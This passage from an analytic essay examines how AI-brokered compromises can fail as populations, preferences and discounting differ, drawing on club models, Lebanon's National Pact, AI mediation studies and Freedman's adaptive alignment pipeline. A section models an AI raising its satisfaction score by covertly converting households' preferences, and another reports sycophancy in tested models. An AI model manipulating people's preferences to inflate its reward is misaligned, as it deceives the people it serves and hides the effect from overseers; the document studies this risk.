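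Here is a version of his example with invented sizes. A club has 130 members and can grow or shrink in blocks of ten. Its median member would like 120, but at that size the new median member would want 100, and the club would then stay there. If the club grew to 140, it would go on to 150. Let the median member's loss in each period be the square of the distance from 120, measured in blocks. Staying at 130 gives a loss of 1 in every period, or 1/(1 − β) in total. Cutting to 120 gives no loss in the first period and a loss of 4 in every later one, or 4β/(1 − β) in total. The member therefore prefers to stay at 130 if β is at least 0.25, despite liking 120 better. Growing would give a larger loss than either.

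Patience preserves the arrangement here, as it did in the coin-toss example, but the decisive voter dislikes the club's size. Roberts finds that such standstills disappear when β is small enough. If any unexpected shock ended the standstill at 130, the club would shrink and would not grow back to 130.

The same reasoning applies to expulsion. Roberts considers groups such as workers' cooperatives, in which each member prefers the smallest club that still includes them. If life outside is not too bad, the senior half of a cooperative of 80 may vote out the junior half, and 20 of the remaining 40 may then vote out the other 20. The 40th member casts a deciding vote for the first expulsion knowing that the second will remove them. If being removed would be bad enough, that member blocks the first expulsion instead. A music majority thinking of excluding quiet households would have to consider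 who would be in the majority afterwards.

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) builds on Roberts's model and applies the idea to political reform. An elite prefers a constitutional monarchy, in which it shares some power with the middle class, to an absolute monarchy. But the middle class could then introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. With invented payoffs to the elite of 5 under absolute rule, 8 under limited reform and 2 under democracy, refusing reform is worth 5/(1 − β). Reform followed by democracy one period later is worth 8 + 2β/(1 − β), so the elite refuses reform whenever β is above 0.5.

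An AI enforcer could change this result by guaranteeing that the limited reform would stay in place, even temporarily. If the guarantee held for *T* periods before democracy followed, the elite would accept the reform once β^*T* was at most 0.5, which takes seven periods at β = 0.9. The drawback is that the newly enfranchised would have no say over the next step until then, and everyone would have to trust the enforcer to end the guarantee on time. In the village, a similar guarantee could persuade the music households to admit quiet families who would help pay for the heating, if the newcomers could not vote on the calendar for several years.

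### Lebanon's fixed ratio

Lebanon is a much larger historical test. Its National Pact of 1943 was an unwritten power-sharing agreement between Christian and Muslim leaders. Parliament had six Christian deputies for every five Muslim ones, a ratio based on a 1932 census held under French rule. According to Fanack's *Population of Lebanon*, that census put Christians at close to 53 per cent of the population. Their share of seats, 54.5 per cent, was therefore roughly proportional to the official count.

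There has been no official census since. Country Studies, a reference work on individual countries, explains that governments deliberately avoided a full update, and that Christian communities, chiefly the Maronites, feared losing their privileges if a count showed a Muslim majority. The margin was narrow enough to justify the fear, since even at *d* = 0.005, half a percentage point a year, a share of 53 per cent could fall to 50 per cent in six years.

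The ratio lasted until the Taif Agreement of 1989, which was meant to end a civil war that had begun in 1975. Taif gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, and a new census would not by itself change that. The ratio of seats to people can still change, but without a census nobody can say officially by how much. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* reports that the Doha Agreement of 2008 gave more power to the Shiite constituencies represented by Hezbollah, and argues that the balance of power still does not match reality.

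Rania Maktabi, a scholar quoted in The Nation, argues that Muslims were already a majority when modern Lebanon was created, so there was never a demographic case for Christian dominance. If she is right, the terms of the compromise never fitted the population, rather than going out of date as it changed. The dispute is partly about whom the census should have included. It counted Lebanese living abroad, and *Demography and Politics in Lebanon under the Mandate* argues that these emigrants, who were mostly Christian, were a key factor in the religious ratios. Later figures don't settle the matter, since Fanack cites an unofficial count from 1956 that still put Christians at about 54 per cent.

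The pact faced other strains besides the fixed ratio. el Khazen (1991), in *The Communal Pact of National Identities*, describes it as two bargains, one to reconcile Maronite and Sunni ideas of what Lebanon was and one to settle the country's position toward the outside world, mainly Syria. A conflict in the region could therefore upset the pact without any change in the population, and the war did draw in Palestinian armed groups, Syria and Israel. El Baba (2024), in *Roots of Lebanon's Sectarian Politics*, partly blames the French Mandate for building religious division into the institutions. Because there were so many causes, we can't tell from this case how much the fixed ratio contributed to the war. The case does show that leaders may protect a fixed division by refusing to measure the population, and that the fixed seats changed only after a long war.

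An AI administering such a division would make this kind of ignorance harder to maintain. It would probably hold enough records to estimate the population's make-up at any time, so somebody would have to forbid it to make or publish the estimate. Publishing would let people correct the terms early, but it could also give the losing side an exact measure of its grievance while the other side still had the power to refuse a change.

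### Who counts as a party

Every proportional rule needs a list of the people it covers. Counting people instead of households can be enough to reverse a result. If each of the original 60 music households has one member and each of the 40 quiet ones has three, the split changes from 60–40 to about 33–67.

On a contractual view, the parties are the people who made the agreement, and newcomers take the terms as they find them because they saw the calendar before they bought a house and the price may have reflected it. This protects people who planned around the deal. But if five households in 100 sell each year, every original party could be gone in 20 years, and anyone who thinks the dead should not bind the living will doubt that neighbours who left long ago should. Measuring drift would not reveal this problem, because if each buyer shared the seller's tastes, *d* would be zero and the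 terms would still fit, even though none of the current residents had agreed to them.

The opposite view is that everyone now subject to the terms counts equally, however they came to be there. A jury built from recent answers, like Freedman's, in effect does this, because it treats a newcomer the same as an old resident who has changed sides. Equal standing from the first day also gives recruiters what they want. A waiting period of, say, three years would make recruitment slower and less certain, but it would leave genuine newcomers without a voice until it ended.

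Unlike newcomers who chose to come, children live under terms they had no say in and can't bargain over, and they will live under them longer than anyone else. Counting children only when they reach adulthood is simple but ignores their present interests. Giving parents extra votes recognises those interests, but a father who loves loud music may use his daughter's vote to get more of it. An AI could try to estimate what children want or will want, but someone would need a way to challenge the estimate on their behalf.

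Roberts formally analyses whether a planner should count people who have not yet joined. If the planner maximises only the welfare of current members, its objective changes whenever the membership does, so it keeps abandoning its earlier plans. Roberts considers it more plausible to count potential members too, which gives the planner a stable objective but can favour admissions that the present majority would vote down.

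His model assumes a fixed list of potential members who all exist throughout, so it leaves out people not yet born. The terms themselves may affect how many people are born and who they are. For example, a village that cuts its music evenings may attract different families, who have different children. An AI that counted only people who would eventually exist could raise its score by choosing terms that brought easily satisfied people into the village, which is a version of the manipulation that Klassen and colleagues warned about.

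Discounting does not solve this. At β = 0.9, a benefit ten years away counts for about 35 per cent of the same benefit today. That may describe how residents weigh their own future evenings, but applying the same discount to the claims of a child born in ten years is a separate moral decision, and the child has had no chance to object. A more modest approach is to keep some evenings unassigned for future residents, much as a computer system reserves memory for later users. Present residents would lose the use of those evenings unless the AI lent them out on terms that everyone understood to be temporary.

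## When preferences change

If ten of the 60 music households come to prefer quiet, a proportional rule will switch ten evenings from music to quiet. Whether it should depends on why those households changed. They may have had babies, answered the AI's yearly question the morning after an unusually loud concert, or been sent articles about hearing loss by the AI for two years.

*Constructive Alignment* distinguishes several kinds of preference that people hold at once: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Hunger or arousal can change what people want within hours, while identities and values usually take years to shift. Terms that last for years should presumably be based on the preferences that change slowly, so the AI needs to know more than what people want on the day it asks them.

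### Which changes justify new terms

A change in preferences that comes from reflection or experience is usually a good reason to revise a compromise. The households with babies have learned something about loud evenings that they didn't know when they agreed to 60 of them. Their neighbours may still be entitled to some notice, but the old division was based on wishes that ten households no longer have.

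*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but if he takes up the life, he will dislike it. Suppose he has bargained for 20 quiet evenings a year to write in the hall, and after a year he hates writing. He hasn't discovered a mistake, because he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. An assistant that served only Derek would have to choose between his earlier and later wishes, with no obvious way to decide. In a compromise, however, his neighbours gave up those evenings because he wanted them. Holding Derek to his old ambition would make them keep giving up the evenings for something he no longer wants, which is a strong reason to follow his later preference.

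Temporary swings in preference don't justify new terms, but they can be hard to recognise. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may use the same words whether she has a craving, in which case refusing is what she asked for, or has reconsidered how she wants to live, in which case refusing overrides her new decision.

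Waiting helps to tell lasting changes in preference from temporary ones. The hall's AI could count a household as having changed sides only if it gives the same answer twice, three months apart. If 15 music households ask for quiet after a loud concert and 12 of them have changed back three months later, the AI moves three evenings instead of 15. But under this rule, parents with a newborn also have to wait three months. Some temporary changes also deserve a response while they last. A family in mourning may badly want a silent month, which the AI could arrange by swapping a few dates without changing the yearly division.

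Preference changes that the AI causes are the hardest to judge. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants the AI never to do this, even if he later becomes a believer, but once he believed, he would want the AI always to do it, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

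When an AI has changed someone's preferences, as it did Bob's, its involvement is a reason to look more closely at the change but doesn't settle whether the change should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems welcome. For example, an AI might introduce a villager to choral singing, which he dreads beforehand and loves afterwards.

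In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) distinguish two ways an AI model can change its position during a conversation. It can revise its position in response to new evidence, a new argument or a neglected value, or it can give in to insistence, displeasure or repetition. The same distinction applies to people. A household that came to prefer quiet after reading reliable research on hearing loss can give its neighbours a reason for the change, but one that gave in to repeated notifications can't. Accuracy alone isn't enough, though, because an AI could send accurate articles that all favour one side. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody has to decide which grounds for revision count as principled.

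They ran a small trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both of which have newer successors, and found that the models tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and scored poorly on the quality of their revisions. An AI mediator that tended to follow users' views would move the terms toward whichever households complained most.

### Whether agreement lasts

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who accept an AI-brokered compromise still accept it a year later.

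Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known experiments, on the Habermas Machine, in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions to select the best candidates. The members rank the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the members rank those too, and then they choose between the original winner and the revised one. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

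*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided after the process, and the researchers replicated their findings with a demographically representative sample from the United Kingdom. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

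These results describe opinions during and just after the sessions. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none in which researchers later asked participants in an AI mediation whether they still endorsed what they had agreed to. Participants in the experiments were also asked to endorse a statement of common ground, which is easier than continuing to give up 40 evenings a year.

The AI may itself have caused the fall in division. Members may have moved closer because they met good arguments, or because they read an agreeable text, since the system selects the statements it predicts people will like most. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the philosopher Volpe's criticism that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he didn't think discussion should be steered toward consensus. But participants in the experiments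 could criticise each draft and vote against it, which gave them some protection against a merely soothing one.

Better evidence on duration comes from a human-moderated deliberation. *America in One Room* brought a random sample of 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in small groups and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 answered much the same surveys but didn't attend. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups until after the November 2020 presidential election.

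Over the weekend, Republicans' and Democrats' average positions moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had most sharply divided them. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, while the control group hardly moved. But ten months later, the participants had moved considerably back toward their original positions. They still differed from their original answers, but the difference seems to disappear when they are compared with the control group.

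Other effects lasted longer. About a year after the weekend, participants favoured Biden over Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. They were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference in voting to this greater engagement. They didn't ask the policy questions again after the ten-month survey, so the study can't show whether opinions on policy changed further. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin discusses the possibility of automated deliberation and draws on a larger experiment with a one-year follow-up, but the main question is again how people vote rather than whether they still support a joint agreement.

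Comparing September 2019 with July 2020 to measure drift would have put the weekend's effect on *d* near zero, because opinions had moved a long way and then come back. A compromise drafted by an AI on the Sunday afternoon would have reflected views that many participants no longer held by the following summer.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversal doesn't undermine deliberation as a form of public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have heard the competing arguments. Afterwards, participants return to their usual friends and media, and in this case to an extremely polarised campaign. On this view, the weekend improved people's judgment and the campaign distorted it. Under the three-month rule for the hall, the weekend's views would be treated as the distorted ones because they didn't last.

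The considered view may well be the better guide for a recommendation to a government. But a compromise has to work for people in their ordinary state of mind, because that is when they must keep it.

### Changing the people instead of the terms

An AI scored on people's satisfaction has an incentive to manipulate them, as Klassen and colleagues warned. Carroll and colleagues analyse this incentive with an extension of the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI's actions move the world from one state to another and each step earns a reward. They add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and so change the reward that the same step earns. Designers must therefore decide whether to use the person's evaluation at the start,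 at the end, or at each moment along the way.

Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that moment, roughly as a recommender system does when it maximises clicks, can reward an AI for changing those preferences. In Bob's case, the first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 because he still objects, and each later one scores +100 because he has come to like them. The total over three steps is 100, which beats leaving him alone, so the AI is rewarded for converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the person can change once and can't change back. If the AI can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the original one, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will change them.

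The same thing could happen in the hall. Suppose the AI can't alter the calendar, and its yearly score adds up the share of evenings that each household likes. With 60 evenings of music and 40 of quiet, the score is 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 52. A persuasion campaign would annoy people enough to cost 2 points this year, but it would permanently convert three quiet households to music, the most that *d* = 0.03 allows. From next year, the score would be 63 × 0.6 + 37 × 0.4 = 52.6. If the AI weights next year's score by β, the campaign pays when

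0.6β/(1 − β) ≥ 2,

which requires β to be at least about 0.77. In the coin-toss example, patience helped the parties to keep their compromise. Here it makes manipulation more attractive to the AI. Fixing the terms doesn't prevent this, and may encourage it, since changing the households is then the only way to raise the score. To anyone watching the approval figures, the compromise would simply seem to be growing more popular.

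A low β would rule out this campaign but could encourage quicker forms of influence. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately and damages trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid that problem. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is safe in general.

Scoring the AI by people's original preferences has a different drawback, because it rewards the AI for keeping those preferences fixed. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned what he wanted, it will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he recovers on his own. An AI trained on the tastes of the hall's original households would likewise have a reason to reverse any later change of mind. Updating the AI from time to time may not help, because people whose old preferences it has preserved may ask to keep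 them. A review that relied on asking them would not reveal the problem.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each has a flaw. Judging everything by the person's final preferences leaves the AI free to manipulate those preferences along the way. If one set of preferences is treated as correct, somebody has to choose it. Using the preferences that people would have developed without the AI gives up on improving them and requires knowledge of a history that never happened. A stricter version, which forbids the AI to disturb that natural development, often leaves it with nothing useful to do.

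Their most cautious proposal permits a policy only if it is at least as good as having the AI do nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative that is better by some of those preferences is worse by others. This is like a compromise in which each person's possible future selves can all veto a policy, and the AI does nothing by default. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that passes.

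These are formal results from small invented examples, and they assume that the AI knows how people's preferences work and how they change. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even with no theory of how to do it.

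*Constructive Alignment* addresses the same problem by proposing to govern the AI's influence directly. Under its standard, people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, empowering and protected against manipulation, and that they would endorse on reflection. The persuasion campaign in the hall would fail this standard if the three converted households would object on learning that the AI had recruited them to raise its score. The proposal is conceptual, and applying it would require a way to measure reflective endorsement.

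Such measurement can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate, although the odds were identical. Similarly, the quiet households may respond more warmly if an AI asks whether they want to keep their 40 evenings than if it asks whether they accept losing 60. Somebody other than the AI should therefore choose the wording, at least where the AI's score depends on the replies.

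### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Even when a change in preferences is plainly legitimate, finding out about it takes time and money. Tessler and colleagues note that a widely praised revision of the US rules for allocating kidneys took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. At *d* = 0.02 a year, a population's values could move by 0.4 in that time. Freedman argues that AI developers will postpone or skip retraining because repeating the whole process is expensive. Her pipeline, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, is meant to make updating cheap.

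It begins with a large set of comparisons in which many people say which of two outcomes they prefer. From these, the system learns a small number of *reward bases*, which are scoring functions that everyone shares, and a set of personal weights for each individual. With *K* bases, person *n*'s reward for outcome *i* is

*R*ₙ(*i*) = *w*ₙ₁*v*₁(*i*) + *w*ₙ₂*v*₂(*i*) + … + *w*ₙ*ₖ**v*ₖ(*i*).

The system allows for mistakes in people's choices. It assumes that a person who gets reward *R*(*i*) from option *i* and *R*(*j*) from option *j* picks *i* over *j* with probability *e*^*R*(*i*) / (*e*^*R*(*i*) + *e*^*R*(*j*)), so mistakes are more likely when the two rewards are close. It then finds the bases and weights that best fit the recorded choices.

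For the hall, two bases might be liveliness and rest. Suppose a calendar with 60 music evenings scores 6 for liveliness and 4 for rest, and a calendar with 40 music evenings scores 4 and 6. A household that weights liveliness at 1 and rest at 0.2 gives the first calendar a total of 6.8 and the second 5.2. If the household has a baby and its weights change to 0.2 and 1, the totals swap. The system has to learn only the two new weights to register that the household now prefers the second calendar.

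When a decision is due, the AI drafts a varied list of candidates for the jury of personal models to vote on. Freedman's main choice is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Under this rule, near-copies don't split their supporters' vote, which matters because language models tend to write several versions of the same answer.

Later, when values may have shifted, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The system keeps the bases fixed and fits only the new group's weights, which takes far less work than starting again. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that as few as ten comparisons per person could be enough. The system then adds the new models to the pool from which it draws its juries.

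Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She used six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire as bases: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She set the typical weights by hand. The 16th-century group was 75 per cent traditionalist and 25 per cent reformist, the 20th-century group was half traditionalist and half liberal, and the 21st-century group was 70 per cent progressive and 30 per cent conservative. Each simulated person made 20 comparisons, from which the system estimated their weights.

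The estimates were fairly accurate. Freedman checked how often a person's estimated model ranked a pair of new answers in the same order as their true model. The agreement was 0.91 for the 16th century, 0.86 for the 20th and 0.90 for the 21st.

She then formed juries of 30, drawing each kind of jury 200 times, and had them choose among ten answers to each of three questions about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft trials. Besides instant-runoff voting, she tried plurality, which counts only first places; Borda, which gives points for every place in the ranking; and Copeland, which favours the candidate that wins the most head-to-head contests. For juries from a single century, the same answer won most often under all four rules in seven of nine cases. In the other two, the rules favoured different answers on the same side of the question. For juries with ten members from each century,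 the rules agreed in only one case of three.

In the mixed juries, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer on women's rights, which refuses equal rights on religious grounds. Borda and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century favourite, which would extend the vote to women in orderly steps. The rules split the same way on marriage. A rule that relies mainly on first choices can favour a united bloc, while one that uses the whole ranking is more likely to select an answer that many jurors can tolerate. The choice of rule therefore matters most when values are changing and the jury includes people from before and after the change. Groups could also take turns, an option that Klassen and colleagues raise.

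This demonstration uses synthetic data. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two fresh instances of the same model rated how far each answer supported the six concerns. Freedman notes that she specified the groups' values herself, which largely determines the winner for a uniform group. The experiment shows that the system can recover values that fit its bases and turn them into a decision, but not how well real people's changing values would fit those bases.

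### How far the jury can lag behind

If the jury includes people recruited over several periods, some of their answers will be out of date. Freedman limits this with a sliding window, in which the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last ω periods. She measures error as the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the jury's values to match the population's, and shows that

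error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)*d*/2.

Estimation error arises because the system doesn't recover each juror's values exactly, and sampling error because a jury is only a sample. The last term is for staleness. Values move by at most *d* per period, so the population of *j* periods ago differs from today's by at most *jd*. A jury with equal numbers from each of the last ω periods has an average lag of at most

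(0 + *d* + 2*d* + … + (ω − 1)*d*)/ω.

The numbers from 0 to ω − 1 add up to ω(ω − 1)/2, so this equals (ω − 1)*d*/2. With ω = 5 and *d* = 0.02, it is 4 × 0.02/2 = 0.04.

The village is a concrete example if music and quiet count as one unit apart. Suppose the number of music households over five years is 60, 58, 56, 54 and 52. A jury drawn equally from those years is 56 per cent music, four points above the current figure, so a proportional rule would give music four evenings too many. Majority rule could do much more damage. If the number had instead fallen by the same steps from 56 to 48, the jury would still be 52 per cent music, and music would get all 100 evenings despite now being the smaller side.

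A shorter window reduces staleness but leaves fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error. Adding jurors reduces this error only slowly when there are many bases. With six bases, the rate Freedman expects implies that halving the error could take more than 32 times as many people. The best window, like the best interval between reviews, depends on how fast values drift.

The window also dampens temporary swings. If 15 households in 100 change sides for one year, they shift a five-year jury by only three points. For the same reason, a lasting change takes five years to register fully. But the method does not account for why people changed. Freedman deliberately leaves open whether the population has new members or the same people have new values, and the formula treats households that the AI has manipulated like any others. After five periods of manipulation, every juror would come from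 a population that the AI had influenced, and a perfectly accurate jury would endorse the result.

The fixed bases can also miss new concerns. Suppose the hall's bases are liveliness and rest, and many households begin to worry about its carbon emissions. No combination of the two weights can express that concern, and the follow-up questions, which all come from the original set, may never mention it. Quiet evenings use less electricity, so these households would start to favour them, and the system would infer that they wanted more rest. It might take evenings away from the music households even though solar panels would have satisfied everyone. The error bound would not reveal the mistake, because it compares the jury with the closest match to people's values that the bases allow. Correcting it would require new bases and another round of the large-scale data collection that the method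 was designed to avoid.

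## Why fixed weights do not give a stable compromise over time

A compromise can fail even if drift (*d*) is zero throughout, meaning that nobody moves away, changes their mind or meets new circumstances. This can happen when an AI gives each party a fixed weight and the parties differ in how patient they are or in what they expect to happen. Most of the evidence is mathematical and concerns any decision-maker, human or machine, that serves several people.

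### Parties who differ in patience

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, ask whether a group can rank plans consistently when its members have different discount factors. They assume that:

- The group chooses one stream of benefits, *c*₁, *c*₂, and so on, which all its members share. Each amount lies between 0 and 1.
- Each member values a stream by adding up β^*t* *u*(*c*ₜ), where β is strictly between 0 and 1 and *u* is increasing and twice continuously differentiable. Members can differ in both β and *u*.
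- A collective utility function, also twice continuously differentiable, ranks the streams for the group. If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking is time consistent. It doesn't change when the same benefit goes in front of both streams and delays everything else by a period, or when a benefit that both streams share takes a different value.

They prove that the group's discount factor must then equal one member's. If all the members have different discount factors, the group's ranking must be that member's ranking, and the other members' wishes have no effect on it.

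Averaging the discount factors does not avoid this. In one of their examples, one member has a discount factor β of 0 and another has a β of 1, extreme values that simplify the arithmetic. Suppose a steady stream gives 10, 10 and 10 over three periods, and a late stream gives 11, 4 and 16. The member with β = 0 counts only the first period and prefers the late stream, by 11 to 10. The member with β = 1 counts all three periods equally and also prefers the late stream, by 31 to 30. An AI that used the average, β = 0.5, would value the steady stream at 17.5 and the late one at 17, so it would choose the steady stream even though both members prefer the late one.

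Voting can fail too. If a member with β = 0.5 joins and the group can also choose an early stream that pays 12, 4 and 13, majorities prefer late to steady, steady to early, and early to late. Every stream then loses to another. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), reports that non-dictatorial voting methods in general lead to intransitive decisions of this kind.

Fixed weights produce a particular kind of inconsistency. Suppose that Mara (β = 0.9) and Tom (β = 0.5) own a wood, and an AI manages it for them with equal weights. It can fell the trees in year 5, which benefits each of them by 10, or in year 6, which benefits each by 13. Judged from year 0, the totals are

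10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) ≈ 6.22 and 13 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) ≈ 7.11,

so the AI plans to wait. If it judges afresh in year 5, the totals are

10 × (1 + 1) = 20 and 13 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 18.2,

and it fells the trees at once.

Neither owner has changed their mind. Mara always prefers to wait, because 13 a year later is worth 11.7 to her, while Tom always prefers not to, because it is worth only 6.5 to him. But from five years away Tom hardly cares about either outcome, so Mara's preference determines which option has the higher total. As the date approaches, Tom's preference counts for more. The AI would drop the plan to wait in year 4, when the total is 13.78 for waiting and 14 for not waiting.

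Jackson and Yariv show that this happens whenever members share the same *u*, at least two with different discount factors have positive weight, and the weights stay fixed. The group is then *present-biased*, which means it plans to be patient later but becomes impatient when the time comes. The wood is a special case because it pays out only once. For such choices, the AI could use the average discount factor of 0.7 every year without contradicting itself, and it would always choose to fell in year 5. The three-period example shows why this fails for longer streams.

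In their laboratory experiments, people chose payment streams for others, to whom the experimenters had assigned different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the choosers made one-off choices between fixed streams. To test whether choosers would abandon a plan, experimenters would have to let the first period pass and then ask them again.

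### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal also argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two requirements. One is that a plan which is best today should still be best tomorrow. The other is that the group should judge the future in the same way whatever the date. A group that gives up the date requirement can keep its plans, provided that its weights change in the right way. After τ years, a person who started with weight *w* must have a weight proportional to *w*β^τ. In the wood, Tom's share of the total weight in year 5 is therefore

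0.5⁵/(0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.05.

With weights of 95 and 5 per cent, waiting in year 5 is worth about 11.4 and felling is worth 10, so the AI keeps to its plan.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, derives the same rule for AI agents. Engineers usually give an agent a *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the present situation and action. Pitis assumes standard axioms of rational choice and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' values. If the group must also stick to its plans, and the weights can't depend on the past, every member's discount factor has to equal the group's. Pitis therefore lets the weights depend on history by multiplying each person's weight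 by their discount factor at every step. The AI needs to store only one extra number for each person or objective.

He illustrates the problem with forgetting using an agent that serves two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play objective, which has β = 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work objective, which has β = 0.9. Playing once and then working forever gives a total of 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working from the start, so the agent plays today and plans to work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever, for a total of only 1.00. An agent that remembered having played would start work on the second day.

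Tom might well object to losing 90 per cent of his original weight to keep the AI consistent. Millner and Heal defend weights that change over time with the example of twins who inherit a fortune in equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. A planner who started afresh with equal weights ten years later would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would find unfair. But Tom has received nothing from the wood by year 5. The formula lowers his weight because time has passed, whether or not he has enjoyed anything, so the argument about Ada does not apply to him.

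Tom could accept the falling weight if Mara compensated him early. In year 0, felling in year 5 is worth about 0.31 to him and waiting until year 6 about 0.20, so an immediate payment of 0.11 would make up the difference. Mara values waiting about 1.00 more than felling at that date, so she would still gain after paying him. In year 5, Tom would need 3.5 to agree to wait and Mara would gain only 1.7, so they could no longer make this bargain. If they make it in year 0, Tom will be tempted to break it once he has spent the payment.

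Real households may also change their weights over time. Millner and Heal cite a study by Adams and colleagues of household spending, which strongly rejected a model with fixed weights and a single household discount factor. The study found considerable support for a model in which the weights changed over time as consistency requires.

Consistency is harder to defend when different people decide at different dates. Pitis points out that it lets the preferences held in the first period dictate every later decision. Millner and Heal imagine a country that decides in each generation how much oil to extract. They expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, since earlier generations have no say. They offer this as a prediction and leave open whether it is right.

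One of the two ways Pitis suggests to limit the first period's control is for the AI to reset the weights every *N* steps. In the wood example, a reset every three years would leave the plan intact, but a reset every five years would come in year 5, and the AI would fell the trees. The result depends on when the resets happen to occur.

His preferred method, *historical discounting*, moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values at every step. Suppose the AI uses Mara's β as its own, and each year combines 90 per cent of Tom's carried-forward weight with 10 per cent of his original one. Tom's weight relative to Mara's falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and then 0.225 in year 5. His share of the total weight is then about 18 per cent instead of 5, and it would never fall below 16 per cent. The AI still waits, since waiting is worth about 13.2 and felling 12.25. If the owners'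 preferences changed, the AI could also use new starting weights, so the original ones would have less and less effect.

### Parties who differ in their beliefs

Fixed weights also cause trouble when parties disagree about facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. They want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, which means no other policy would be better for one without being worse for the other. Each judges the policy by their own beliefs.

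In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake evenly gives each 20, but they could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not carry out this policy.

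Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must use each party's own beliefs to evaluate that party's prospects, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine observes. In effect, the machine settles bets between the parties. If the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and Harsanyi's fixed weights are correct.

Suppose that the music and quiet groups in the village start with equal weights and disagree about whether the council will renew the hall's grant. The music group puts the probability at 0.8 and the quiet group at 0.2. If the council renews it, the music group's new weight is

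(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the quiet group's is 0.2. If each group's welfare is the logarithm of its share of the evenings, the shares equal the weights, so an even split becomes 80 evenings and 20. Before the council decides, each group expects to win and prefers this deal to a guaranteed even split, with an expected welfare of −0.50 instead of −0.69.

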